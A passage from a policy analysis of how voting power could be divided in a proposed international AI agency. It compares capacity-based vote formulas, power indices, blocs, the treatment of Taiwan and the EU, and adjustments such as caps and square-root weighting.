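If votes follow computing power or money, all four need China for almost any coalition against the United States. If votes follow hosted compute, the Gulf states might have about 4%, based on a rough estimate from existing sites. They and China would together have about 14%, so they would need one more small partner to block a decision that requires 85% of the votes. Japan's share is unknown, but it is one of six G7 countries that may have about 5% between them. China and all six would have about 15%, which may or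 may not be enough to block.

If votes are divided by data-centre spending, China and any one country with more than 1.1% of the votes can together block a decision that needs 85%. If votes are divided by private funding, the United States needs only about two more percentage points to pass the decision, so South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the Gulf states would need China and nearly every other country to block it. If votes are divided by owned compute, they would need China and roughly two-thirds of the votes that neither China nor the United States holds.

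The chip formulas give more varied answers. The table shows the partners each would need at 85%.

| Formula | South Korea | Japan | Netherlands | Gulf states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All wafers | None | Any other region | China, Taiwan or South Korea; perhaps Japan | Practically no votes |
| Advanced logic | US, Taiwan or China | US or Taiwan; perhaps South Korea or China | US or Taiwan | US or Taiwan |
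| AI chip fabrication | Taiwan | No votes | No votes | No votes |
| Component cost | None | No votes | No votes | No votes |
| Chip equipment sales | No votes | None | None | No votes |
| Value added | Japan, Taiwan, the EU or China | South Korea, Taiwan, the EU or China | South Korea or Japan, just barely | At least two large members, or one and most small ones |

A country with no advanced fabs can join Taiwan in blocking a decision, but this gives it little leverage, because Taiwan can block the decision alone and has no reason to offer anything in return. The Netherlands would have more leverage under the value-added formula. If it votes separately from the EU and has 3.1% of the vote, it could block a decision together with either South Korea or Japan, which have 12% each. These shares are rounded, however, so the combined vote could fall a fraction of a percentage point short of the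 share needed to block.

South Korea's voting power varies the most across the formulas. It could pass ordinary decisions alone if votes followed component cost, but would have no votes if they followed equipment sales. If votes followed all wafers, South Korea could block decisions that require an 85% majority by itself, but would need a partner to block those that require 75%. Even the Americas would have enough votes to be that partner, by a margin of half a percentage point.

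Japan and the Netherlands do best when votes are divided by equipment sales. Together they have 52.6% of the votes, so they can block any decision and pass ordinary ones over American opposition.

None of the ten formulas gives the Gulf states a veto. They would get one only if the agency counted unbuilt data centres, or if it counted public money and left out the United States and China. Gulf negotiators would presumably argue for one of these measures.

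### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf index is the usual measure of how often a member's vote would change the outcome, which a list of blocking coalitions doesn't show. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose introduced the idea in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The index is the member's share of all such cases:

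Banzhaf index of member *i* = *η*ᵢ / (*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *η*ₙ)

Here *η*ᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which member *i* is critical, and *n* is the number of members.

A member can have votes but be unable to affect any decision. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) gives the example of Luxembourg in the Council of the European Communities from 1958 to 1972. China would be in the same position if votes followed equipment sales. It would have 3.5% of the votes, but they would never turn a loss into a win at any of the four thresholds, even with Singapore's added. At the 75% and 85% thresholds, a decision would need all three of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so each would have exactly a third of the power.

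The simplified agency is an example of the calculation with more members. The United States has 72% of the votes, China has 10%, and nine other members have 2% each. These eleven members can form 2,048 coalitions, counting the empty one, and 548 of them have at least 85% of the votes.

| Winning coalition | How many | Members critical to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, China and two small members | 36 | All four |
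| US, China and three to six small members | 420 | US and China |
| US, China and seven to nine small members | 46 | US |
| US and seven small members | 36 | All eight |
| US and eight or nine small members | 10 | US |

The United States is critical 548 times and China 456 times. Each small member is critical 36 times, 8 times with China in the coalition and 28 times without it. The total for all eleven members is 1,328, so the United States has 41.3% of the voting power, China 34.3% and each small member 2.7%.

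China's power over decisions is more than three times its share of the votes, because without China's support the United States needs the votes of seven of the nine small members to pass a decision. China loses this advantage if decisions require 75% of the votes.

| Threshold | United States | China | Each small member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than half, or two-thirds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
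| 75% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 85% | 41.3% | 34.3% | 2.7% |

If a decision requires 75% of the votes, the United States is only three percentage points short, and either China or any two small members can make up the difference. China therefore has hardly any more power than a small member, even though it has five times as many votes.

Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, found that members' shares of power in the International Monetary Fund also change considerably with the voting threshold. Petróczy calculated that the United States, with 16.49% of the votes, has 23.26% of the power when decisions need half of the votes but only 2.90% when they need 85%. Japan, China and Germany also have 2.90% at the 85% threshold, although only the United States has a veto.

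This follows from what the index counts, although it seems absurd. Among the IMF's 191 members, very few of the possible coalitions reach 85%, and most of those only just do. Nearly all of them would fail without Japan too. The index compares members with each other, and their scores always add up to 100%, so it can't show that the agency as a whole has become less able to act. In the simplified agency, half of all coalitions can pass a decision at 75%, but only 27% can at 85%.

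Petróczy suggests choosing the threshold that brings each member's share of power closest to its share of the votes, which is 58% or 59% for the IMF. For the simplified agency, it is 77% or 78%. The United States would then have 77% of the power, China 4% and each small member 2%. That threshold would suit a government that thought the votes themselves were fair, but China would probably prefer 85%.

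### If the small members vote together

If the nine small members agree to vote the same way, the agency effectively has three voters, and the bloc has 18% of the votes.

| Coalition | Votes | Reaches 85%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China alone | 10% | No |
| Bloc alone | 18% | No |
| China and bloc | 28% | No |
| US alone | 72% | No |
| US and China | 82% | No |
| US and bloc | 90% | Yes |
| US, China and bloc | 100% | Yes |

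Both winning coalitions need the United States and the bloc but not China, so the United States and the bloc each have half of the power and China has none. The nine small members had 24% of the power when they voted separately, so forming the bloc roughly doubled their power without changing their number of votes.

The bloc keeps its veto if one member leaves, because the United States, China and that member would together have 84% of the votes, one point short of the 85% needed. If two members leave, the bloc loses its veto, because their votes and China's are enough for the United States to reach 85%. China's power then rises to 5%, the same as that of each member that left.

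Each member of the bloc gains too, although it shares control of the bloc. Ruff and Pukelsheim show in *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules* that a member's chance of deciding the outcome is its chance of deciding how the bloc votes, multiplied by the bloc's chance of deciding the agency's vote. If the bloc follows the majority of its nine members and everyone is equally likely to vote yes or no, a member decides the bloc's position 27.3% of the time, and the bloc decides the outcome half of the time. Each member therefore decides the outcome 13.7% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a small member that votes separately.

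In return, a bloc member would have to vote against its own wishes about 36% of the time. Governments may not accept that on matters of security. When the United States and its mostly Western partners set up the satellite organisation Intelsat, the United Kingdom insisted that European countries should be free not to vote as a bloc, according to Forethought. Formal blocs have existed elsewhere, such as in the UN's trade and development conference, UNCTAD, but members of different blocs reached agreement informally and never used the formal conciliation procedure.

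Intelsat's early rules also suggest how the United States might respond to such a bloc. If members couldn't agree unanimously on a key decision, passing it required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. In the simplified agency, the same coalitions could pass a decision under that rule as under an 85% threshold. But after 60 days, Intelsat decisions on matters such as the budget and launches needed only 8.5% besides the American votes, so that the Europeans couldn't block them forever.

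With that second step, the United States could pass a decision with either China or any five small members. If the nine small members voted separately, China's power would fall from 34% to 15%. But if they voted as a bloc, the step would help China, because the United States could then pass a decision with either China or the bloc. China and the bloc would each have 20% of the power, and the United States would have 60%.

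### Are all coalitions equally likely?

The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight, as if governments voted independently and at random, which they don't. If the United States and the nine small members always voted together against China, China would lose every vote, yet the index would still assign it 34% of the power. Ingham and Kolodny make this point about voters in a persistent minority, whom a measure based only on the rules cannot distinguish from other voters.

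Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, reply that the index is meant to isolate the part of a member's power that comes from the voting rule, not to predict votes. It deliberately ignores who the members are and what they want. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), they argue for a unified approach to studying power that comes from the voting rule and actual power.

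The reply seems right for people drafting a treaty. They can't know which governments will be allies in twenty years, but they can fix in advance a rule that leaves a member powerless however countries align. The reply is less useful to a government deciding whether to join next year, because that government already knows who its opponents are. China, for example, should not accept 10% of the votes just because their calculated share of power is 34%.

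The exact percentage also depends on how the other countries' 18% would divide, which nobody knows. If one country had 6% and eight had 1.5% each, China's power at the 85% threshold would fall to 28%, while America's would stay at 41%. Other indices give different results for the original simplified agency.

| Index | United States | China | Each small member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banzhaf | 41.3% | 34.3% | 2.7% |
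| Shapley–Shubik | 52.7% | 22.7% | 2.7% |
| Felsenthal | 25.0% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The Shapley–Shubik index applies the Shapley value to votes, so it credits the member whose votes bring a coalition to the threshold. The Felsenthal index counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members and divides the credit for each one equally among its members. In the simplified agency, these are the 36 coalitions of the United States, China and two small members. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) applies the index to the IMF, where it gives 111 of 188 countries no power.

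Petróczy rejects the Shapley–Shubik index for the IMF because earlier research found that it underestimates the largest member's influence in bodies with a few large members and many tiny ones. That reason doesn't apply to the simplified agency, where the Shapley–Shubik index gives the United States more power than the Banzhaf index does. *Voting Power*, a history of these measures, explains that influence is not a fixed amount that members divide among themselves, so how often a member's vote decides the outcome may be more informative than its share of power. If all other members vote at random, the American vote decides the outcome 54% of the time, China's 45% and a small member's 3.5%.

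All three indices agree about the bloc of nine, giving it and the United States half of the power each and China none. This result follows directly from the list of winning coalitions, so it deserves more confidence than the 34% figure.

### If American allies vote together

Researchers have tried to include likely alliances in the calculation. Petróczy's review of work on the IMF describes an index by Aleskerov and colleagues that accounts for members' economic and political ties. By this index, the group of countries that the Netherlands represents has more power than the United States at an 85% threshold. Strand and Rapkin studied regional blocs instead and found that the United States stayed dominant in nearly all cases, though a united Europe could rival or overtake it.

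For an AI agency, the most obvious voting bloc is the United States and its allies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy want democracies to cooperate on building AI infrastructure, and such a coalition might also vote together. The table uses an 85% threshold and assumes that some of the nine small members in the simplified agency always vote with the United States, while the others and China vote independently.

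| Allies voting with the US | Their combined votes, including the US | Power of the American bloc | China | Each remaining small member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 41.3% | 34.3% | 2.7% |
| Three | 78% | 45.7% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Five | 82% | 61.4% | 11.4% | 6.8% |
| Six | 84% | 78.9% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Seven | 86% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With six allies, the United States needs one more point to pass a decision. Any remaining member can provide it, so China has no more power than a country with 2% of the votes. With a seventh ally, the bloc can pass everything by itself.

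If votes were divided by estimated hosted compute, the United States and the rest of the G7 would hold about 77%. With a 75% threshold, they could pass decisions on their own. If the threshold were 85%, they would need another 8 points from China or from countries such as South Korea, Taiwan, India, Malaysia and the Gulf states. The United States would have good reason to seek the Gulf states' support, but their 4 points would be only half of what was needed.

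The allies come closer to control when votes are divided by value added. The United States, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the EU together have 84% of the votes, which is enough to pass decisions that require 75% but one percentage point short of 85%.

China does better if all wafers count towards votes. With a two-thirds threshold and seven regions voting independently, it has 30.5% of the power, almost exactly its share of the votes. Southeast Asia has 5.3% of both. If the Americas, Europe with the Middle East, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan vote together, they have 64.7% of the votes, two points short of two-thirds. They can then pass a decision with either China or Southeast Asia, whichever asks for less, so those two regions have equal power, at 20% each.

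## How membership changes the shares: Taiwan, the European Union and absent powers

The vote shares so far mostly assume that every country joins the agency. If some stay out, each member gets a larger share without building or buying anything.

Taiwan's membership matters most when votes depend on AI chip production. If Taiwan joins, it can decide everything alone. If it stays out, South Korea has a majority. If the agency counts Taiwan's factories as Chinese, China can decide everything alone. When votes depend on computing power, the United States can pass decisions that require 75% of the votes alone if China stays out, and China can block decisions that require two-thirds alone if the United States stays out.

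### How an absence raises the other shares

An absence multiplies every remaining share by the same factor:

new share of member *i* = 100% × old share of member *i* / (100% − old share of the absent members)

In the simplified agency, the United States has 72% of the votes. If two of the nine small members stay out, its share rises to 72 / 96, or exactly 75%, which is enough to pass decisions that require 75% on its own. If China and three small members stay out, its share is 85.7%, and it can pass any decision on its own.

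A treaty could prevent this by keeping the absent countries' capacity in the total and leaving their votes uncast. The United States would then have 72% of the votes regardless of who else joined. But if the United States stayed out, the other countries could cast only 28% and would never pass anything, so this rule works only if the largest power is certain to join.

### Taiwan's place in international bodies

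In 1971 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the government in Beijing and expelled the government in Taiwan. Taiwan also lost its observer status in the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, as *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO* recounts. Taiwan still campaigns every year to join the UN. When the latest campaign began in September 2026, its government accused China of misinterpreting the resolution to justify excluding Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches annual campaign for U.N. inclusion* (2026).

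Taiwan joined the WTO by a different route, because membership there is open to any customs territory that runs its own trade relations, whether or not other governments recognise it as a state. Taiwan applied to the GATT in January 1990 and to the WTO in December 1995. Ministers approved its membership in the WTO's *Accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu* (2001), a day after approving China's. The WTO protocol shortens the name to "Chinese Taipei", and the WTO dates its membership from 1 January 2002, twelve years after the first application.

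Taiwan also belongs to the Asian Development Bank, as "Taipei, China", according to IndexMundi's *Taiwan International organization participation*. The bank may be the closer precedent, because its members' votes depend mostly on how many shares they hold, and China is a member too.

An AI agency inside the UN system would probably have to exclude Taiwan. An independent one could adapt the WTO's approach and admit any territory that licenses its own chip exports. China would have to tolerate Taiwan's membership, as it does at the WTO, where all members have equal votes. But the stakes would be much higher if votes were based on AI chip production, because Taiwan could then outvote all the other members combined.

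### Who gets the votes for Taiwan's factories

The table uses WireScreen's shares of AI chip fabrication in 2025 and compares three ways to treat Taiwan's 90%.

| Treatment of Taiwan's capacity | South Korea | United States | China | Can pass alone at | Can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan votes (90%) | 6% | 3% | 1% | Taiwan: all four | Taiwan: all four |
| Left out | 60% | 30% | 10% | South Korea: more than half | South Korea: all four. US: 75%, 85% |
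| Credited to China | 6% | 3% | 91% | China: all four | China: all four |

If the agency leaves out Taiwan's capacity, South Korea and either the United States or China can together pass decisions that require two-thirds of the votes. The United States and China therefore have equal power at that threshold, despite their unequal shares. When decisions require 75% or 85% of the votes, South Korea needs the United States, and China's votes never change the outcome.

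China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, so its negotiators might well ask for the third row. The case for it is weak if votes are supposed to reflect what a government can do. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the parts of the supply chain that a country's companies supply from those on its territory, and warn that neither link establishes government control. Beijing doesn't control Taiwan's territory either. It can't send inspectors into a Taiwanese fab or order the fab to stop production, so the agency would be giving China votes for capacity that China couldn't put under the agency's rules.

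If Taiwan were left out, the agency's inspectors would also have no right to enter the factories that make most of the world's AI chips.

The 60%, 30% and 10% are also much less certain than they look, because removing nine-tenths of the total makes every rounding error about ten times as large. If WireScreen rounded to whole percentages, South Korea's share without Taiwan could be between 52% and 68%. At the top of that range, South Korea could pass decisions that need two-thirds of the vote on its own. China's share could be between 5% and 16%, and the upper figure is just enough to block decisions that need 85%.

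How the agency counts wafers from TSMC's factory in Arizona could matter even more. WireScreen may have counted them as Taiwanese. If the agency counted them as American and they made up more than 4% of the world's AI wafers, the United States would have a majority without Taiwan as a member. If the world uses 100,000 to 150,000 AI wafers a month, 4% is only 4,000 to 6,000, well below the factory's output.

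Two broader measures of advanced chip production have better sources. The Federal Reserve has figures for chips made with processes of 5 nm and below in the third quarter of 2023, and the OECD has figures for all logic chips below 20 nm in September 2025.

| Measure | Taiwan as a member | Largest shares without Taiwan | China with Taiwan's capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips, 2025 | 90% | South Korea 60%, US 30%, China 10% | 91% |
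| 5 nm and below, 2023 | 52% | South Korea 38%, US 31%, China 0% | 52% |
| Logic below 20 nm, 2025 | 45% | US 44%, South Korea and China about 20% each | 56% |

If China gets Taiwan's votes, it can pass ordinary decisions alone in every row. Without Taiwan, South Korea's majority depends on WireScreen's figures. By the Federal Reserve's figures, South Korea could only block decisions that need two-thirds of the votes or more, and by the OECD's, the United States would be in that position instead. China could also block decisions that need 85% by the OECD's figures, but it would have no votes by the Federal Reserve's.

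If all wafers count, Taiwan's absence raises China's share from 30.0% to 36.2%, even if China claims none of Taiwan's factories. China could then alone block decisions that need a two-thirds majority. Japan's share rises from 13.9% to 16.8%, enough to block decisions that need 85%. If Beijing wanted a wafer formula, it would therefore have another reason to keep Taiwan out.

### Why Forethought leaves Taiwan out

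Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding members of its proposed project to make China more likely to take part. China isn't a founder either, because Forethought presumes the United States wouldn't accept it. Both can join later by buying equity, and the draft treaty invites Taiwan under its WTO name, Chinese Taipei.

Taiwan is not a founder, but the draft's voting rules would make it hard to exclude. Excluding a willing applicant is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block Taiwan's exclusion alone, and China could not force it. However, non-founders can buy only 23% of the equity between them, so Taiwan's share could never be much more than that, however many chips it made.

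This seems a sensible compromise for a project that bases votes on money. It would be harder to defend in an agency that based votes on chip production, because the founders would be excluding 90% of what they had agreed to count.

### Without the United States or China

The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, so it could plausibly stay out of an AI agency too. By Epoch AI's estimates, countries other than the United States host 28% of the world's AI computing power, and China alone hosts about 10%. In an agency without the United States, China would therefore have 35.7% of the votes.

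China could then block decisions by itself at the two-thirds, 75% and 85% thresholds, because the other members together would have only 64.3% of the votes. No other country could block a two-thirds decision by itself. China would still need support to pass anything. In the simplified agency without the United States, it would need three of the nine small members for an ordinary decision and five for a two-thirds decision.

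China holds its two-thirds veto by a fairly small margin and would lose it if its true share of the world total were below about 9.3%. An older estimate, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gave the United States about 75% and China 15%. With those shares, China would have 60% of the votes in an agency without the United States, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. The newer estimate has better coverage, so a veto is more likely than a majority.

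The table repeats the calculation for the four formulas based on computing power or money. The first two result columns are for an agency with every country except the United States, and the last two are for an agency with every country except China.

| Formula | China's share without the US | China can block alone at | US share without China | US can pass alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
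| Hosted compute | 35.7% | Two-thirds, 75%, 85% | 80.0% | More than half, two-thirds, 75% |
| Owned compute | About 25% | 85%, perhaps 75% | 84.2% | More than half, two-thirds, 75% |
| Private AI funding | 21.1% | 85% | 86.0% | All four |
| Data-centre spending | 42.1% | Two-thirds, 75%, 85% | 77.8% | More than half, two-thirds, 75% |

If votes follow private funding, China holds only 3.6% of them, but its absence lifts the United States over the 85% threshold, and the other members can no longer block it. If votes follow owned compute, China's absence leaves the United States less than one percentage point short of that threshold.

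China would help the United States more by leaving than by staying and voting no. At an 85% threshold in the simplified agency, the United States needs seven of the nine small members to pass a decision that China opposes, but only three if China leaves. Any three small members can block a decision with China's support, but they would need seven if China left.

The agency could achieve much less without the United States than without China. Its rules would cover about 90% of the world's AI computing power if China stayed out, but only 28% if the United States did. Without the United States, a limit on training runs would not apply to most of the computers capable of the largest runs, so China's veto in the agency would affect rather little.

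### One European vote or twenty-seven

The European Union's membership and voting rights vary between international bodies. In the WTO, the EU and its member states are all members, and when the EU votes, it casts one vote for each of its states that belongs to the WTO. In the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the EU votes on matters where the states have given it the power to decide, and the states vote on the rest. The EU joined the fusion project ITER as one member. In the IMF, only the states are members.

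The WTO and FAO rules prevent double counting, because the EU and its member states can't both vote on the same question. A capacity formula could follow them by letting the EU cast the sum of its members' shares. The total would be the same as if the states voted separately, but no outside country could win over only some of them.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The table combines this figure with the other shares from the current hosted-compute estimate and adds three supply-chain formulas.

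| Formula | EU's combined share | If the EU votes as one | If its states vote separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted compute | About 5% | With China, has exactly the 15% that falls short of a veto at 85% | The US needs only states with 3 of the 5 points to pass at 75% |
| All wafers | About 6% | Can block at 85% with Japan | Japan needs states with just over 1 point |
| Value added | 11% | Can block at 85% with South Korea, Japan, Taiwan or China | The Netherlands may be able to block at 85% with South Korea or Japan |
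| Chip equipment sales | 25.7% | Can block at 75% and 85% | The Netherlands can do so alone |

If votes were divided by hosted compute, the United States would be three points short of 75%. A united EU could make up the difference, since the two together have 77%. If the EU's states voted separately, the United States could reach 75% without the most reluctant ones. But even a united EU couldn't block the United States on its own, because China or several smaller countries could also supply the three points.

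Europe's plans would do little to change this. Abecassis and colleagues list five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip were as powerful as 2.5 H100s, the five sites would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If that total grew only 2.5-fold a year, the new sites would make up 1% of it at the end of 2027.

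The EU would do no better if votes were divided by the number of wafers produced. Counted as a single economy, it would rank sixth in the world on that measure, just above Singapore, according to the OECD.

Under the value-added formula, voting as one helps the EU as a whole but leaves the Netherlands less free to bargain. The United States, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan together have 73%, two points short of 75%. The Netherlands, with 3% to 5%, could supply those two points alone and ask for something in return. If the EU votes as one, the Dutch government has to persuade the other 26 members first, though the concession would then be worth more because the EU brings 11 points.

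The Netherlands would lose most clearly from a common EU vote if votes were based on equipment sales. It supplies all of the EU's votes under that formula, so a common vote would add nothing to its share and would give 26 other governments a say in how to use its veto. The Dutch government decides on export licences for ASML's machines, and it would be odd if it did not also control the votes the country received for making them. The FAO's division by subject would probably suit the Netherlands better than a single European vote on everything.

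The EU would have the most influence in the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose, which excludes the United States and China. If every other country joined, the EU would hold 5 of the remaining 18 points, which would give it 28% of the votes and a veto at the 75% and 85% thresholds. The blueprint's own, older world shares (75% for the United States and 15% for China) would leave only 10 points, so the EU would have half of the votes and a veto at every threshold.

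### An agency of American allies

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy propose a coalition of democracies. If it became an agency, its members might be the United States and eight allies, the nine countries Forethought names as founders.

Nobody has published hosted compute for all nine founders on the same basis. The blueprint's figure of 79,000 H100-equivalents covers the six G7 countries other than the United States, including France and Italy, which aren't founders. If the Netherlands, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand together have as much as France and Italy combined, the eight smaller founders also have 79,000, against 1,079,000 for the United States. The United States would then have 93.2% of the votes and could pass any measure even if the other eight all opposed it.

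This conclusion holds even if the assumption is fairly inaccurate. To stop the United States at an 85% threshold, the eight would need more than 12.7 of the 18 points of world computing power that belong to countries other than the United States and China. Taiwan, Malaysia, India, France, the Gulf states and every other country would have to share the remainder, which seems very unlikely.

The United States would therefore have far more power under this formula than with the 52% that Forethought proposes. Part of the gap arises because the 52% is a share of a total that includes more than the founders' equity. If only the founders' equity carried votes, the United States would have 77.6%. The other eight founders would still have more than three times the share that computing power would give them, and any decision that needed 85% would require some of their votes.

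The next table applies other formulas to the same nine countries. The ranges cover cases where the data don't give a founder's share separately.

| Basis for votes | US share | Thresholds at which the US passes alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought's equity, all of it | 52.0% | More than half |
| Forethought's equity, founders only | 77.6% | More than half, two-thirds, 75% |
| Hosted compute (estimate) | About 93% | All four |
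| Private AI funding, 2025 | 91% to 94% | All four |
| Value added, 2022 | 49% to 58% | More than half, probably |
| Chip equipment sales, 2024 | 45.2% | None |

Forethought chose 52% for political reasons, but the figure falls within the range for value added. If Washington argued in negotiations that its computing power entitled it to more than 90% of the votes, the eight could reply that the group depends on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory, and that counting everyone's contribution to chips would give the United States about half.

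AI chip production is a poor basis for dividing votes in this group, because its nine members make only about 9% of the world's AI chips. South Korea would have two-thirds of the votes and the United States one-third, and countries as important to the industry as Japan and the Netherlands would have none.

If China joined the nine and votes were allocated by hosted compute, China would have about 11.5% of the votes and the United States about 82.5%. China couldn't block anything alone, but the United States could no longer pass decisions requiring an 85% majority without support from China or some of its own allies. China's membership would therefore make the allies' votes matter for the first time.

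Forethought gives the smaller founders protection that vote shares don't show. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If votes followed the location of those data centres, the United States would have 50%, enough to block any decision but not to pass one. The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Forethought doesn't specify whether one country could use them alone. If so, New Zealand could stop a training run approved by members with more than 90% of the votes.

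## Mixing the formulas and limiting the largest vote

An agency can base votes on AI capacity and still stop the largest member from deciding everything alone. It can give every member some votes regardless of capacity, use the square root of each member's capacity, cap the largest share, or average several measures of capacity.

The table applies these adjustments to the simplified agency of eleven members.

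| Adjustment | United States | China | Each small member | US can pass alone at | Can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 10% | 2% | More than half, two-thirds | US: all four |
| 20% of votes shared equally | 59.4% | 9.8% | 3.4% | More than half | US: all four |
| Square roots | 34.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% | None | US: two-thirds, 75%, 85% |
| 25% cap, excess shared in proportion | 25% | 25% | 5.6% | None | US and China: 85% |
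| 25% cap, excess shared equally | 25% | 14.7% | 6.7% | None | US: 85% |

Averaging the formulas requires real data for each measure. If hosted compute, AI chip fabrication and private funding count equally, the United States has about 53% of the votes and Taiwan 30%. Taiwan alone can then block decisions that need 75% of the votes, but not those that need two-thirds.

### Basic votes

Basic votes are votes that every member gets equally, before the formula divides the rest. If they make up a fraction *b* of all votes and the agency has *n* members, then

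vote share of member *i* = (1 − *b*) × *s*ᵢ + *b* × 100% / *n*

Here *s*ᵢ is the member's share without basic votes. With 20% basic votes and eleven members, each member gets 1.8 percentage points and keeps four-fifths of its old share. The United States therefore has 57.6 + 1.8 = 59.4%. China loses slightly, because its 10% was above the average of 9.1%.

The United States now needs the support of either China or any three small members to pass a two-thirds decision. It would lose the power to pass such decisions alone if basic votes made up more than about 8.5% of the total, but it would keep its majority until they reached 35%. In existing bodies, the share of basic votes is below both figures. It is 5.502% in the IMF and 5.55% in the main lending arm of the World Bank, according to the World Bank's *Allocation of Votes by Organization*.

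The IMF originally gave each member 250 basic votes, and that number stayed the same while the other votes multiplied. The IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008) proposed tripling the basic votes and fixing their share of the total, so that later increases in the other votes could not reduce it. An AI agency would need the same protection much sooner. It might give one vote for a fixed amount of computing power and start with basic votes at 20% of the total. If computing power then grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, that share would fall to 7% after one year and 2% after two.

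Basic votes would also have a different effect in an agency as large as the IMF, which has 191 members. If they made up 20% of all votes, each member would get only about a tenth of a percentage point from them. The United States would have 57.7% of the total and China 8.1%, and most of the votes they lost would presumably go to countries with hardly any AI chips.

### Square roots

Taking the square root of each member's capacity shrinks large shares more than small ones:

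vote share of member *i* = 100% × √*c*ᵢ / (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)

In the simplified agency, the square roots of capacity are 8.49 for the United States, 3.16 for China and 1.41 for each small member, which add up to 24.38. Each member's share of the votes is its root divided by that total, or 34.8% for the United States, 13.0% for China and 5.8% for each small member. The United States has 36 times the capacity of a small member but only six times the votes. The nine small members together have 52.2% of the votes, so they can pass ordinary decisions even if both the United States and China object.

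The United States can still block two-thirds decisions, but its share is only one and a half percentage points above the minimum needed. If the 18% outside the United States and China were split equally among eleven countries instead of nine, the American share would fall to 33.0% and the country would lose this veto. In reality, the 18% is spread over far more than eleven countries, though very unevenly.

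Under a square-root formula, members can also gain votes by splitting up. The European Union has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and the square root of 5 is 2.2. If the 27 member states each had an equal share of that 5%, their separate roots would add up to 11.6, more than the United States' 8.5. The actual division is less even, so the total would be lower, but the EU would clearly still want its members to vote separately.

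In 1946, Penrose argued for giving countries votes in proportion to the square roots of their populations. If each delegate votes as the majority at home wants, this rule gives citizens of large and small countries about the same influence. No similar argument applies to chips, so here the square root is only a convenient way to narrow the gaps between countries' shares.

An agency could compress the capacities less than a square root does by raising each to a power between a half and one. As the power falls from one, the United States loses its two-thirds majority at about 0.92 and its simple majority at about 0.69. Mild compression increases China's share, but no power between zero and one raises it much above 13%, so compression alone can't give China a veto over decisions that need 85% of the votes.

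### Caps

A cap sets a maximum share of the votes for any member. The agency must also decide what to do with the votes above the cap, and its choice matters a great deal to China. The following calculation assumes a cap of 25% and proportional redistribution of the excess votes.

1. The United States drops from 72% to 25%, which frees 47 points.
2. The other ten members have 28 points between them. China has 10 of the 28, so it receives 16.8 of the 47 points and rises to 26.8%. Each small member receives 3.4 and rises to 5.4%.
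3. China is now above the cap as well. It drops to 25%, and its excess of 1.8 points goes to the nine small members.
4. Each small member ends with 50 / 9 = 5.6%.

China more than doubles its share, to the same level as the United States, without adding any chips. If the ten members instead share the 47 points equally, each gets 4.7. China then ends with 14.7%, slightly too little to block decisions that need 85% of the vote.

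The method of redistribution also matters at caps other than 25%. At the 85% threshold, any cap on the United States below 58% gives China a veto if the excess votes are redistributed proportionally, but only a cap below 22% does so if they are redistributed equally. American negotiators who accepted a cap would therefore have good reason to insist on equal redistribution.

With a cap of exactly 25%, the United States couldn't block decisions that need 75% of the votes, but with a cap of 26% it could.

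If the agency cancels the votes above the cap, the cap hardly works. The United States keeps 25 votes, but only 53 remain in total, so its share is 47.2%. A treaty would have to apply the cap to shares after redistribution, not to the number of votes each member starts with.

### Averaging three measures

A mixed formula gives each measure a weight, with the weights adding up to one:

vote share of member *i* = *w*₁ × compute share + *w*₂ × fabrication share + *w*₃ × investment share

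The table uses equal weights, Epoch AI's figures for hosted compute, WireScreen's for AI chip fabrication and Stanford HAI's for private funding in 2025.

| Member | Hosted compute | AI chip fabrication | Private funding | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | 3% | 82.9% | 52.6% |
| Taiwan | In "All others" | 90% | In "All others" | At least 30.0% |
| China | 10% | 1% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
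| All others | 18% | 6% | 13.5% | At most 12.5% |

The United States can pass ordinary decisions alone. Taiwan can block decisions that need 75% or 85% of the vote, but it is 3.3 points short of blocking those that need two-thirds. To close that gap, its shares of computing power and funding would have to add up to more than 10 points before averaging. Taiwan would probably have to host over half of all the AI computing power outside the United States and China, which seems very unlikely.

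To pass a decision that requires a two-thirds majority without Taiwan, the United States needs China's support and about three-quarters of the remaining votes. If China also objects, the United States falls about 1.5 percentage points short even with all the remaining votes. It would therefore need either Taiwan or China for every such decision, which is awkward for an agency that wants both as members.

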